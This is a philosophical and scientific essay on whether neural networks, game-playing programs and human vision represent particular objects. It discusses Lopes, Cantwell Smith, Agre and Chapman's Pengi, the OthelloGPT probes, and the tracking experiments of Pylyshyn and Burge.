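Lopes takes the first premise from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who pointed to max-pooling. In this operation, the network compares a filter's responses across a small neighbourhood, say 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, and passes on only the largest. Later layers therefore receive the information that the pattern occurred, but not exactly where. For the second premise, Lopes cites the 2012 paper on the neural network AlexNet. Its developers said that the network's higher layers treated two images as similar if the images produced lists of 4,096 numbers that lay close together.

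The third premise matters most, and Lopes defends it with an argument from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another, so we need to explain what fixes the respect in which the two red shapes are alike. If we explain it by saying that their resemblance is like others the network met in training, we must then explain what fixes the respect in which those resemblances are alike, and so on without end. Following Jerry Fodor, Lopes also argues that this explanation is circular. Two things can be alike only in some respect they share, so similarity presupposes the sameness it was supposed to explain.

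According to Lopes, such a network represents a "half-entity", Quine's term for something to which questions of identity don't apply. Lopes quotes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who say that a network can learn to recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter as a category of similar pictures without any idea of him as an individual. The network would then be like Quine's infant, who recognises more mama but not mama as an individual.

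Lopes suggests keeping these networks and pairing them with a "language of thought", an inner code with symbols and a grammar. Once statistical learning has brought the network's activity close enough to what cats have in common, that activity would trigger the symbol CAT, and the second system would reason with it. He also grants that some researchers can set the problem aside. They may have no interest in explaining concepts, or may take the networks' success as evidence that philosophers ask too much of them.

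### Does representing objects require the apparatus?

The regress is a serious problem for anyone defining a concept by similarity alone, but it is less clearly a problem for a trained network, which doesn't have to define anything. A filter that responds to red responds to both the red triangle and the red square, and its weights determine the respect in which it treats them alike. If content depends on function, as teleosemantic theories hold, then the filter can represent red because training shaped it to indicate red, without any appeal to a further resemblance.

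Lopes is right that closeness can't be identity, because closeness isn't transitive. But a classifier that gives each picture exactly one label sorts pictures into sharp classes, and "has the same label as" is transitive. The labels still don't distinguish individuals, since all cats get the label "cat". Researchers in image recognition often use "object identity" for the kind of thing in a picture, and Lopes moves from there to identity in the logician's sense. Representing one doesn't require representing the other. A system could have a perfect concept of a cat but be unable to tell two cats apart, or it could follow one cup through a shuffle without any concept of a cup.

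The remaining step in Lopes's argument is the inference that a system without Quine's apparatus of individuation doesn't represent objects. Lopes concedes that, according to the psychologist Susan Carey's work, children meet Quine's criteria before they master a language, and so places the apparatus in the language of thought rather than in words. But if researchers credit infants with the apparatus because of what infants do, there is some reason to credit a network that does the same things. To deny that the network has it, Lopes would need independent evidence that infants have inner symbols and the network doesn't.

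Some tasks that depend on identity also seem not to require a symbol for "same" or any quantifiers. The castling flag in a chess program works without them, and so does the numbering of the six shell-game arrangements. Lopes could reply that such systems merely carry information about objects and don't represent them. The disagreement may be about what representing an object requires. If it requires being able to think of the object as one among others, using the concepts "same" and "another", the chess program doesn't represent objects. But the program may represent them if all it needs is a state whose correctness depends on which individual is there. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues for a view closer to the second of these, on which perception can represent particular bodies without Quine's apparatus.

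The apparatus would not be sufficient either. Suppose an engineer gave a phone with face unlock a symbol for its owner and a full set of rules for "same", "another" and "every". The phone could then represent the possibility that two people look like its owner, which is an advance. This is similar to the possibility that worries the traveller about her suitcase, but the phone would have no way to check it. The owner's identical twin would trigger the symbol as readily as before, and the phone would still unlock.

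Lopes's argument is also limited to convolutional networks, and Buckner's link to empiricist abstraction depends on max-pooling, which many newer image models don't use. Today's language models easily handle "the same apple" and "another apple". Quine judged by verbal behaviour, so he might have had to count this in their favour. Lopes, who asks for symbols with the right internal structure, would want to know how the models do it.

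### Cantwell Smith on taking objects to be objects

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith set a standard that even a system with all of Quine's apparatus might not meet. He used the word "registration" for how a thinker finds the world intelligible as made up of objects, properties and relations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that Smith complained that early AI researchers took objects for granted and gave their programs symbols for them. He held that seeing the world as containing discrete objects is an achievement of intelligence that a theory of intelligence has to explain.

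The world doesn't come already divided into objects. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) reports that Smith compared it to a group of islands, where the number of islands depends on how small an outcrop counts as one. Smith thought that neural networks, which start from masses of fine detail, reflect this better than older programs did, but he still denied that they register objects. Mitchell thinks Smith's criticism fits language models especially well, because they learn from text in which people have already divided the world into objects.

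Smith describes a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. Smith argues that the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive".

An engineer could reduce the problem by having the computer check the stick's serial number. The computer would then reject the new stick unless the trickster had copied the number too, since a serial number is only a more exacting description that a second stick could also fit. The same trick can fool people, but according to Smith, a person, unlike the computer, can understand that the file went to the wrong stick even though everything looked right, and can care that it did.

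Smith built this into his conditions for taking an object to be an object. The system must distinguish how things appear from how they are, defer to the world when its representations conflict with it, and care about the difference. It must also take itself to be something that knows objects. Smith called thought that meets this standard "judgment" and skilled processing that doesn't "reckoning". In 2019 he wrote that no approach to AI, existing or on the horizon, had begun to address what judgment would involve. Keer was sympathetic but found it hard to tell which parts of this account describe a mechanism and which are a sketch for a future theory to fill in.

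The computer did what its designers built it to do when it copied the file to the stick in the drive, but it failed its owner, who wanted the file on her own stick. It failed by her standard, and Smith thought that nearly all computing systems likewise represent the world in ways that matter to us and not to them. This doesn't imply that the systems can't succeed. An airport's baggage system can read the tags on two matching suitcases and send each to its owner's flight without having any stake in where they end up.

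Still, some of what Smith asked for could matter in practice. Suppose somebody swaps the tags on two suitcases. A baggage handler who understands that a tag is only evidence of whose suitcase it is may notice that the weight is wrong, investigate and correct the record. A machine that relies only on tags will send both suitcases to the wrong place. Engineers could build a machine that weighs each suitcase at two points and flags the tag as possibly wrong when the weights differ. Even if it did not care, such a machine would meet Smith's requirement that the record be open to correction by the world.

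## Representing roles instead of individuals

For many tasks, a system can act on whatever fills a role without knowing which individual it is. A driver who brakes for the car in front doesn't need to know whether it is the same car that was there a minute ago. Researchers call a representation like "the car in front" deictic, from the Greek word for pointing, because what it refers to depends on who is using it and when. Such a representation can fail when the task concerns a particular individual. Cantwell Smith's computer copied a file to "the stick in the drive", but its owner wanted the file on one particular stick.

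### A program that fights bees

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a video game without keeping an explicit model of the game's world. The player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it, while the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube. The bees tend to head for the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds.

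*The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) contrasts Pengi with a conventional program, which would have given the bees names such as BEE-34 and BEE-35 and recorded where each one was. Pengi instead uses what Agre calls entities, such as "the bee I am attacking" and "the ice cube I am kicking". These phrases are only labels for the programmers' convenience. The program itself relies heavily on six visual markers, each of which can rest on something on the screen and move along with it. A circuit of several hundred logic gates, with no memory of its own, receives facts about the marked things, such as whether the space between two of them is free. It then outputs joystick commands and instructions for moving the markers.

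In an episode that Agre works through, the penguin kills a bee as follows:

1. On the first tick of the program's clock, marker 0 goes onto the penguin, where it stays for the rest of the game.
2. Marker 2 moves around among the moving things near the penguin. When it lands on a bee that is closer to the penguin than the current target is, marker 1 jumps to that bee, which becomes "the bee I am attacking".
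3. Marker 3 tries out nearby ice cubes. A cube will do if the space between it and the bee is free and it is not already sliding. Pengi rejects the cube if the bee is both closer to it than the penguin is and heading towards it, because the bee might kick it first.
4. The penguin moves up until it is level with the cube, and then right until it is next to it.
5. The penguin kicks the cube at the bee.

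Pengi doesn't store this sequence anywhere. The circuit keeps testing all the conditions, so the attack stops if the bee flies out of range.

A second bee may come closer while the penguin is still on its way to the cube. When marker 2 reaches this bee in its regular scan, marker 1 moves there too. The second bee is now "the bee I am attacking", and every test that applied to the first bee now applies to the second. If the cube is no longer useful, Pengi uses marker 3 to look for another. The wiring stays the same, and soon nothing in Pengi records that the first bee was the target. If marker 1 later returns to the first bee, Pengi will treat it like any other.

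That is the right thing to do in this game because all the bees follow the same simple rule, so the best move would be the same if any two of them had swapped places. By the equivalence test, the program doesn't need to record which bee is which.

Pengi follows an individual bee for as long as a marker rests on it. For example, it tests whether the marked bee is moving towards the ice cube, and the result would be useless if the marker kept moving from bee to bee. But Agre and Chapman didn't have to keep a marker on the same bee using the picture alone, because their simulated visual system took its answers from the internals of the game program. Pengi therefore shows that the part of a player that chooses moves can work without names for the bees, but not that the visual part could work without some way of following one bee from moment to moment.

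### What names would cost

A program that has learned what to do about BEE-34 must replace the name with a variable, and match that variable to each new bee, before it can apply the lesson to BEE-35. A rule about "the bee I am attacking" applies to the next bee without these steps. In Agre's example, someone's roommate finishes the corn flakes and opens a new box. A program that names every object must then work out that this morning's box is CFB-137 and not CFB-136, even though the difference doesn't affect breakfast.

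Keeping track of names also takes memory, as following every cup did in the shell game. Recording which of ten named bees is in each of ten known places takes about 21.8 bits, while recording just which place holds the target takes about 3.3.

Matching names to bees causes errors too. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of giving a bee the wrong name in each new frame, and nothing corrects the mistake. The chance that the name is still right after 100 frames is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A program that only has to find the nearest bee can choose again in every frame, so its mistakes don't carry over to the next one.

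Representing roles instead of individuals can make a system much smaller. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) answered Matthew Ginsberg's argument that a system that looks up an action for every possible situation would need an impossibly large table. One of Ginsberg's examples was stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks and whose central circuit has 152 gates. He ran it on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in $45!$, or about $10^{56}$, ways.

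Blockhead manages this by ignoring most differences between arrangements. To dig out a block, it moves whatever is on top to the table without recording what it moved. It has to read the letters because the task depends on them, but it never has to tell two E's apart, since it can use either one.

### Looking again instead of remembering

Around the same time, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more broadly against central world models, most famously in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Many robots of the period built a model of the room, planned a route in it and only then moved. Brooks objected that this was slow and that the model soon went out of date. He built robots from layers that linked sensing to action fairly directly, with one layer for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot should look again instead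 of consulting a stored copy.

People seem to do something similar with their eyes. Dana Ballard and colleagues, in *Deictic Codes for the Embodiment of Cognition* (1997), argued that the direction of gaze works as a temporary pointer, much like one of Pengi's markers. Some of their evidence came from people copying a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, who often looked at the pattern before picking up a block and again before putting it down. They could have memorised the block's colour and position together, but they apparently preferred to look up each one when they needed it.

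Researchers disputed from the start how far this approach can replace stored symbols. In *Situated Action* (1993), Vera and Simon rejected the claim that symbolic theories cannot explain rapid interaction with a changing world. In *Writing and Representation* (1988), Agre was unsure whether Pengi's entities should count as representations. They probably should under Williams and colleagues' definition, since the position of marker 1 encodes which bee is the target and determines which way the cube goes.

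Looking again has an obvious limit. It can tell a robot where a cup is now, but not who put it there.

### Where roles are not enough

More than one object can fit a role. Agre held that an agent has only one "cup I am drinking from" at a time, because a body can do only about one thing at a time. That assumption works less well for bees. If two bees approach from opposite sides at nearly the same distance, marker 1 could keep jumping between them, and the penguin might turn back before it reached either cube. An engineer could add a second role, "the other bee near me". The program would then have to keep the two markers off the same bee, so it would have to treat the bees as separate objects even though they look alike.

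Agre also describes the reverse problem, in which a single object fills two roles. He was reading a newspaper outdoors and put his coffee mug on it to stop it blowing away. When he lifted the mug to take a sip, the wind caught the paper. He had treated the mug as a paperweight and as a cup without connecting the two. Agre suggests that after such a mishap, a person may start to register that the cup they are drinking from is the same thing as the paperweight. This identity has the form of Cohen's $a = b$. It means that one object fills both roles, but it doesn't specify which of the world's cups that object is.

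Roles are harder to rely on when someone new fills the role but something important stays with the previous person. A man in a café borrows ten pounds from the woman in the next seat. She leaves, and somebody else sits down. If he has stored his debt as "I owe ten pounds to the person next to me", he will pay the wrong person. The description "the person who lent me money" would stay true of her wherever she sits, but to act on it next week he must recognise her. Acting on a role that depends on past events therefore requires him to re-identify whoever fills it.

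Pengi also represents threats by role, not as individuals. Agre considered the objection that Pengi might need to keep track of one especially dangerous bee. He replied that it is nearly impossible to follow an arbitrary monster through a video game, as anyone can check by trying. In ordinary life, he said, things that matter in different ways usually look different, and when they don't, people mark them or put them in a special place.

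Agre is right that people avoid such tasks when they can, and marking the bee would remove the need to remember it, as the sticker did in the shell game. But a task can be very hard and still require tracking identity. If every bee survived the first hit with no visible damage and died at the second, a player who lost track of the bee she had hit might have to start again on a fresh one, when one more cube would have killed the first.

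Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard studied a more general form of the problem in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). They used the term perceptual aliasing for cases where different situations produce the same input to a system. This causes problems when the situations require different actions. Their simulated robot had markers somewhat like Pengi's and had to learn to pick up a green block that might lie under other blocks. It used reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its estimates of how much reward each would bring.

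Such a robot's input depends on where its markers are. With a marker on a red block, it may get the same input whether that block is covering the green one or sitting on a different pile. If lifting the red block is worth 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, and the two are equally common, the robot will learn a value of 0.5 for both. In the second situation, it will then lift the red block, which is useless, instead of taking another action whose true value is 0.4.

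Whitehead and Ballard's remedy was to have the robot try different placements of its markers and avoid relying on inputs whose values it had overestimated. This steers it towards placements that separate the situations. The remedy works only if the situations differ visibly. Anna's and Ben's cups look the same, so a robot that fetches them needs a record of what happened earlier.

A marker can itself be a record of this kind. Chapman points out that Pengi can act differently on identical sensor readings because its visual system keeps some state. Two bees may look alike, but Pengi can distinguish them as long as marker 1 stays on one of them.

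### "Mine" and "yours"

Agre and Chapman chose Pengi's roles by hand, but a network trained on the board game Othello learned a role-based code that nobody had designed. In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever giving it a picture of the board.

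Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the network's activity. Probes that were small neural networks could identify whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of about 2%. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probes' output showed a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This is evidence that the network used the board information to predict moves.

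In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work very well if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. If $c$ is $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, then

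$$c = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can recover $m$, but it can't multiply $m$ by $t$ to get $c$. The role-based code also suits the network's task of predicting moves for both players. Each player's move must trap the opponent's discs between the player's own, and with this code the network has to learn that rule only once.

In Othello, labeling discs "mine" and "yours" loses no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the labels back to black and white. Both codes describe what is on each square rather than individual discs. This is close to feature-placing, though with "mine" and "yours" the feature depends on whose turn it is. Othello can't test whether the network represents discs as individuals, because discs never leave their squares, so a disc's square is enough to identify it.

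Later work complicated this account of how the network represents the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argued that the network works out the board from many narrow rules, each suited to a particular pattern of moves, rather than from one general procedure for flipping discs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* found that an Othello network trained on randomly generated games came close to recovering the true structure of the game, while one trained on championship games did not.

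### Relative coordinates in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning systems receive a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. The positions are usually absolute, which means that they are distances from a fixed point such as a corner of the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured everything from one chosen object, the anchor:

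$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_{\text{anchor}}.$$

In the Atari game *Asterix*, the player character might be at (1, 0) with a cauldron at (1, 5), or at (3, 4) with a cauldron at (3, 9). These are different inputs in absolute coordinates, and an agent may have to learn separately how to respond to each. The cauldron's position relative to the player is (0, 5) both times.

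Derstroff and colleagues trained a transformer and a simpler network with each kind of coordinates on 13 Atari games. They scaled the scores so that 1 is about human level. They tested the agents on shifted pictures and on altered versions of the games that the agents had not trained on.

| Measure | Network | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 13 Atari games | Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |
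| Score on 13 Atari games | Simpler network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Score lost when the picture shifts | Transformer | 50% | about 1% |
| Score lost when the picture shifts | Simpler network | 44% | 5% |
| Score lost on altered games | Transformer | 30% | 4% |
| Score lost on altered games | Simpler network | 62% | 7% |

An agent that learned from raw pixels scored 0.69, which was better than the agent given a list of objects in absolute coordinates. A few games, including *Asterix*, account for much of the transformer's larger gain. As expected, shifting the pictures caused only small losses, because a shift doesn't change relative coordinates. Those losses come from chance variation between test games.

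In simulated table football, with the ball as the anchor, the relative transformer conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals against the absolute transformer. That margin partly reflects a weak opponent, since the absolute transformer was also far behind the simpler network with absolute inputs. But the simpler network scored only 330 of 50,000 goals against the relative transformer.

The most informative comparison comes from a game of tag that Derstroff and colleagues built, in which the agent must catch one target among moving distractors. They trained the relative transformer with different anchors. It made 22.4 catches in 500 steps when the anchor was the player, 20.7 when it was the target, 1.4 when it was a fixed landmark and 0.7 when it was a distractor. The absolute transformer made 1.8. Anchoring to a landmark protects against shifted pictures as well as anchoring to the player does, so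 protection against shifts can't explain the gain. The agent does better when its code directly gives the relation on which its next action depends. Agre defined his entities by what the player was doing for the same reason.

Relative coding still represents individual objects, but describes them relative to an anchor. The list has one entry for each object, as before, and adding the anchor's position and velocity back to every entry restores the original list. Without them, we lose only where the anchor is and how it is moving, and the distances between objects stay the same. Pengi's roles discard more, because once marker 1 has jumped to another bee, we can't tell from its new position which bee it was on before.

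In another test, more directly relevant to identity, Derstroff and colleagues changed the order of the objects in the list without changing the scene. The transformer's score hardly changed with either kind of coordinates, while the simpler network lost 85% to 93% of its score. So the transformer doesn't rely on an object keeping the same place in the list, but the simpler network does, even with relative coordinates.

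The transformer still receives some information that depends on identity. In the Atari games, an object's velocity is its current position minus its position one frame earlier, so computing it requires matching each object with itself in the previous frame. Derstroff and colleagues assumed a perfect object detector and, for Atari, took the objects from the game's memory, so the agent, like Pengi, did not have to do the matching itself.

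In the game of tag, the target differs from the distractors in colour, so an agent can identify it in any frame without having tracked it. If the target showed its colour only at the start and then looked like the distractors, an agent without memory would face perceptual aliasing, because the same positions, velocities and colours could occur whichever object was the target. Subtracting the player's position from each object's position would not reveal which one to chase.

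## Object files and the perception of particular things

People can follow a target even when it shows its colour only at the start. They can also follow several identical targets at once, without naming them or knowing what they are. Many psychologists and philosophers conclude that perception picks out individual objects without first needing concepts or language. If they are right, a child may see an apple as one particular thing long before she has Quine's apparatus of "same" and "another".

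### Following identical crosses

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students a screen with ten identical white crosses. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and the rest were distractors. All ten then moved about at random for 7 to 15 seconds, while the students kept their eyes on a square in the middle of the screen. From time to time, a cross turned into a solid square for about a twelfth of a second. The students had to press a key only if that cross was a target. With five targets, they responded to 85.6% of the target changes. They rarely pressed the key for a distractor.

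At the moment of the flash, the students couldn't identify the targets by appearance or motion, because all the crosses had the same shape and colour and kept changing speed and direction. Remembering the starting positions alone wouldn't help either, because every cross had moved. The targets differed from the other crosses only in their history, so the students had to connect each target's position at the start with its position at the flash.

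They could in principle have done this one target at a time, by storing each target's last position, returning to each position in turn, and assuming that the nearest cross was the target. The same method works in Liu and Lee's shell-game videos.

Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment to make this method fail. Eleven graduate students followed four targets among eight items, which moved at an average of 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second (a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). The items changed course about every tenth of a second, and each target always had another item within 1.5 degrees. The shortest path through all four targets averaged 34 degrees. The fastest published estimate for shifts of attention was 4 milliseconds per degree, so visiting all four would take 34 × 4 = 136 milliseconds. In that time an item could travel about one degree,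 so the item nearest to a stored position would often be the wrong one.

Pylyshyn and Storm ran this method on the displays the students saw. At that speed it succeeded less than 8% of the time, or less than 20% if it also predicted where each target was heading. Even under assumptions that favoured it, its accuracy would not have exceeded about 40%. The students responded correctly to 87% of the flashes on targets.

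The calculation assumes that attention sweeps across the space between targets. If attention jumps instead, a jump may take only about 33 milliseconds, however far apart the targets are. If each half of the visual field also has its own mechanism, each mechanism could return to a target about every 67 milliseconds, by which time the target would have moved only half a degree. A tracker that attends to one target at a time might then keep up, and it would re-identify each target by its location alone.

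### Pointing without describing

Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has four or five "visual indexes", pointers that attach to things in view and stay attached as they move. He thought people follow targets using these indexes rather than any description, including a description of where each target was last. Pylyshyn's *The Empirical Case for Bare Demonstratives in Vision* compares an index to the word "this" used alone rather than in a phrase such as "this brown dog".

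He argues that people need such pointers because they take in a scene bit by bit. Someone may notice that something on the table is white and, a moment later, that something is chipped. If her visual system could refer to things only by describing them, then to record that a single thing is both, it would have to store

$$\text{White}(x) \wedge \text{Chipped}(y) \wedge x = y.$$

Cohen wrote this identity as $a = b$. Without an index, the system would have to find the old description and store a longer one for each new feature. If an index $a$ is already on the cup, the system only has to add $\text{Chipped}(a)$. The system must also pick things out to see relations between them. To see that three of ten dots lie in a line, it must specify which three, whatever their colours.

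An index attaches to something because an event such as a flash triggers it, not because the thing fits a concept. The index stores no colour or shape. The visual system nevertheless seems to follow a rule about which changes a thing can go through and still count as the same thing. People tracked items as well as before when the items disappeared gradually along an edge, as if sliding behind a screen, and then came out again. They did much worse when the items shrank to nothing and grew back.

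Pylyshyn admits that an index picks out something less than a full individual. In his theory, it counts as the same thing from one moment to the next only because the index has stayed on it. He agrees with philosophers who say people need concepts to identify individuals in the full sense, but thinks those concepts must eventually connect to the world through something like an index. Pengi's markers are similar pointers.

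### Files that keep features

An index only points to an object, whereas an object file also stores its features. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs developed this idea in *The Reviewing of Object Files* (1992). They gave the example of onlookers in Superman stories who shout that it's a bird, then a plane, then Superman. The onlookers change their minds about what the object is, but "it" refers to the same object throughout.

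In one version of their experiment, a participant sees two frames on a screen, and a different letter appears briefly in each. The empty frames then move to new places, and a letter appears in one of them. The participant names this letter as fast as possible.

Suppose one frame first held a P and another held a K. People name a K slightly faster if it appears in the frame that held the K than if it appears in the frame that held the P. They have just seen a K in both cases, so having seen the letter recently can't explain the difference. The letter's location can't explain it either, because the frames have moved.

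Kahneman and colleagues explained the result in three steps. The visual system first works out which earlier object the current one is, mainly from where things were and how they moved. It then retrieves the contents of that object's file. Finally, it combines the old information with the new, so the person sees a single object moving or changing. Naming is faster when the retrieved letter matches the one on the screen.

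*Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001) cites this result as evidence that the visual system attaches features to objects rather than to places. The result is a problem for Clark's feature-placing because the letter's effect moves with the frame.

Participants could name every letter correctly without connecting letters to frames, so by the equivalence test it makes no difference which frame held the K. They encoded the connection anyway, and it affected how quickly they named the letters. In the experiments with crosses, by contrast, people who lose the connection between a target's past and present positions give wrong answers.

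In Pylyshyn's theory, when something new comes into view, the visual system opens an empty object file for it, and an index connects the file to the thing. Features go into the file later, so a person can follow something before recording anything about it.

### Losing track of which is which

A viewer following the crosses needs to know which items are targets, but not which target is which, because the correct response to every flash stays the same if two targets trade places. With four targets among eight items, there are 70 possible sets of targets, so recording the right one takes about 6.1 bits. If the targets were numbered 1 to 4 at the start and the viewer had to say which item had which number, there would be 1,680 possibilities, and recording the right one would take about 10.7 bits.

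In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, Pylyshyn (2004) gave each target an identifier, such as a number or a starting place, and asked people to recall which target was which. People did this poorly even when they had tracked the targets successfully. They tended to lose track of identities when items came close together, and they confused two targets more often than they confused a target with a distractor. However, Horowitz and colleagues later found that people could report the identities of at least some of the targets they tracked.

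This is puzzling if each target has its own index, because the file connected to that index could store the target's number. Perhaps indexes trade places when targets pass close to each other. Each index would still be on a target, so the viewer could still tell targets from distractors. But then we would expect indexes to slip onto distractors just as often, unless something prevents it, such as the visual system suppressing the distractors.

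Other researchers doubt that people have a fixed set of indexes. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, found that people could track up to eight slow items but only one very fast one. This suggests that the targets share a limited resource. Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, argue that tracking multiple objects doesn't depend on indexes that work before attention.

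Whatever the mechanism is, good tracking doesn't show that the viewer still knows which individual is which. A viewer follows an item by re-identifying it across many very short gaps. If she slips once from target 2 to target 3, she no longer knows which is which, but she still knows that both are targets. To find out whether a machine encodes the identity of each target, a researcher would therefore need to ask it which target is which.

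### Burge on constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that perception represents particular bodies. He rejects an assumption he finds in Quine, Strawson and others, that a creature can represent objects only if it can also represent the general conditions for doing so, such as a standard of sameness. On that assumption, Quine could have accepted that a child's eyes follow an apple and still denied that she represents it as an object.

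Burge distinguishes perceiving something from merely registering stimulation. When a cup of height $h$ stands at a distance $D$, its image in the eye spans an angle of

$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{h}{2D}.$$

A 10-centimetre-tall cup spans a visual angle of about 5.7 degrees at one metre and 2.9 degrees at two metres. A system that responded only to this angle could not tell the cup at one metre from a 20-centimetre jug at two metres. People normally see the cup as staying the same size as it moves away, because their visual systems use distance cues to work out its height. Psychologists call this size constancy. Similar constancies let people see a plate as round from an angle, or a shirt as white under a yellow lamp.

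Burge's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The stimulation that reaches a creature's senses is compatible with many different arrangements of its surroundings.
2. A creature with perceptual constancies separates stable features of its surroundings from changes in the stimulation.
3. To explain how it does this, scientists have to treat its perceptual states as accurate or inaccurate about those surroundings.
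4. Each of these states has a general part, such as "10 centimetres tall", and a singular part that works like "that" and refers to the particular thing that is causing the perception.
5. Many animals have perceptual constancies but no language and no concept of sameness.
6. A creature can therefore represent particular things without Quine's apparatus.

Burge holds that a creature must also be able to track something as a bounded whole over time in order to represent it as a body. This ability doesn't require Quine's apparatus either.

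### From constant properties to one thing

The fourth step doesn't follow from the constancies alone. A camera that corrects for the colour of the light could output "white surface on the left" both at noon and under a yellow lamp. This output separates the surface's colour from the lighting, but it only assigns a feature to a place. Clark could accept every perceptual constancy and still say that vision assigns features of the surroundings to places.

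In *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent*, Barkasi and Openshaw imagine someone whose brain activity signals that something red and square is in front of her. The red square turns blue, and at the same moment another red square takes its place. The activity continues unchanged and is still accurate, because a red square is still there. If it had represented the first square as red, it would now be wrong, since that square is blue. Barkasi and Openshaw conclude that the activity represents redness and squareness occurring together, but not the particular square. They argue that in human vision, a state represents an object only if it tracks that object.

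Burge could reply that the perception refers to whichever square is causing it. It would refer to the first square before the swap and to the second afterwards, and would be accurate both times. The perceiver would represent a particular square at each moment without representing whether it was the same square as before. Constancy and causal contact may well be enough for representing a particular square in this way.

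A robot that has to fetch Anna's cup would need more than perceptions that refer to particular things. If it sees her cup on Monday and Ben's matching one on Tuesday, its two perceptions refer to different cups on Burge's view, but they may differ only in their causes. If the robot's internal states are exactly alike on both days, it can't treat the cups differently.

Burge's requirement that a creature track bodies comes closer to what the robot needs. Constancies can help with tracking, since a system that mistook a receding cup for a shrinking one would have more trouble following the cup. But the main evidence that a creature represents one body over time is that it tracks the body.

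### Can an index be wrong?

A mechanism can track something without representing it. A lead stays attached to one particular dog without representing the dog, and an index could work the same way, with no content of its own. Pylyshyn's account supports this reading, since he suggests that a purely causal connection leaves no room for misperception, because we misperceive a thing only when we perceive it as something it isn't. On theories that require representations to be capable of error, such a connection represents nothing. If a thing counts as the same only because the index has stayed on it, the index also can't move to the wrong thing.

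When a participant responds to a distractor, the experimenter counts it as an error. Someone who ties content to function could also count the index's slip to the distractor as an error. If natural selection favoured indexes because they helped our ancestors track one animal in a herd, an index that jumped to another animal would fail at its function. Whether an index was on the same thing would then depend on the animals and not on the index, so Pylyshyn would have to give up his definition of sameness.

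In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that object files are representations whose parts work like the subject and predicate of a sentence. People can keep tracking an object when its colour or shape changes, and even after they forget those features, so the part of the file that stands for the individual must be separate from the parts that stand for its features. Features can also move between files. If two numbered targets pass close to each other, a viewer may assign one target's number to the other, and the file is then wrong about the object it tracks.

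Swapping numbers between files would also explain why people lose track of which target is which. If a viewer points to target 2 and calls it number 3, her answer alone doesn't show whether an index moved to another target or a number moved to another file.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also note that vision stores some features without using them to follow the object. When an object passes behind a screen, its file stays with it only if the object reappears at a suitable time and place. The file often stays with the object even if its colour has changed completely. The stored colour then works like "red" in "that object is red", which describes something the speaker has already picked out. In some conditions, though, colour does help to guide tracking. The files can also store categories. In a version of the letter experiment, a picture of an apple sped up responses to the word "apple" in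 the same object. Associated words, such as "bread" and "butter", didn't produce this effect.

This is good evidence that object files can be accurate or inaccurate, which most theories of representation require. It is weaker evidence that they resemble sentences, and the psychologist Susan Carey thinks they are more like pictures. It also doesn't show that an index has content by itself. In $\text{Red}(a)$, the symbol $a$ isn't true or false, but it determines which object the whole expression is about. An index could have content in this sense once its file contains a feature. While the file is empty, the index may only connect the perceiver to the object, like the dog's lead.

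### Seeing more than vision can track

Barkasi and Openshaw argue that people can experience objects that their visual systems don't represent. They use "representation" to mean a stand-in that the brain could also produce when no such object is present, as in a dream. In one of their examples, Sally looks at eight to ten pens, pencils and other items on her desk. If vision represents only the objects it tracks, and can track only four or five, it doesn't represent all of these items. Yet Sally seems to see them all and can attend to any of them. Barkasi and Openshaw think she needs only a usable flow of information from an object to see it.

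But the items on Sally's desk aren't moving, and Alvarez and Franconeri found that people can track up to eight slow-moving items, so the limit of four or five may not apply to her. The argument would be safer with 30 pencils, but then it would be less clear that she experiences each pencil and not just a cluster. In one experiment, people looked at about 16 circles for half a second. They could judge the average size accurately but did no better than chance at saying whether a particular circle had been in the group.

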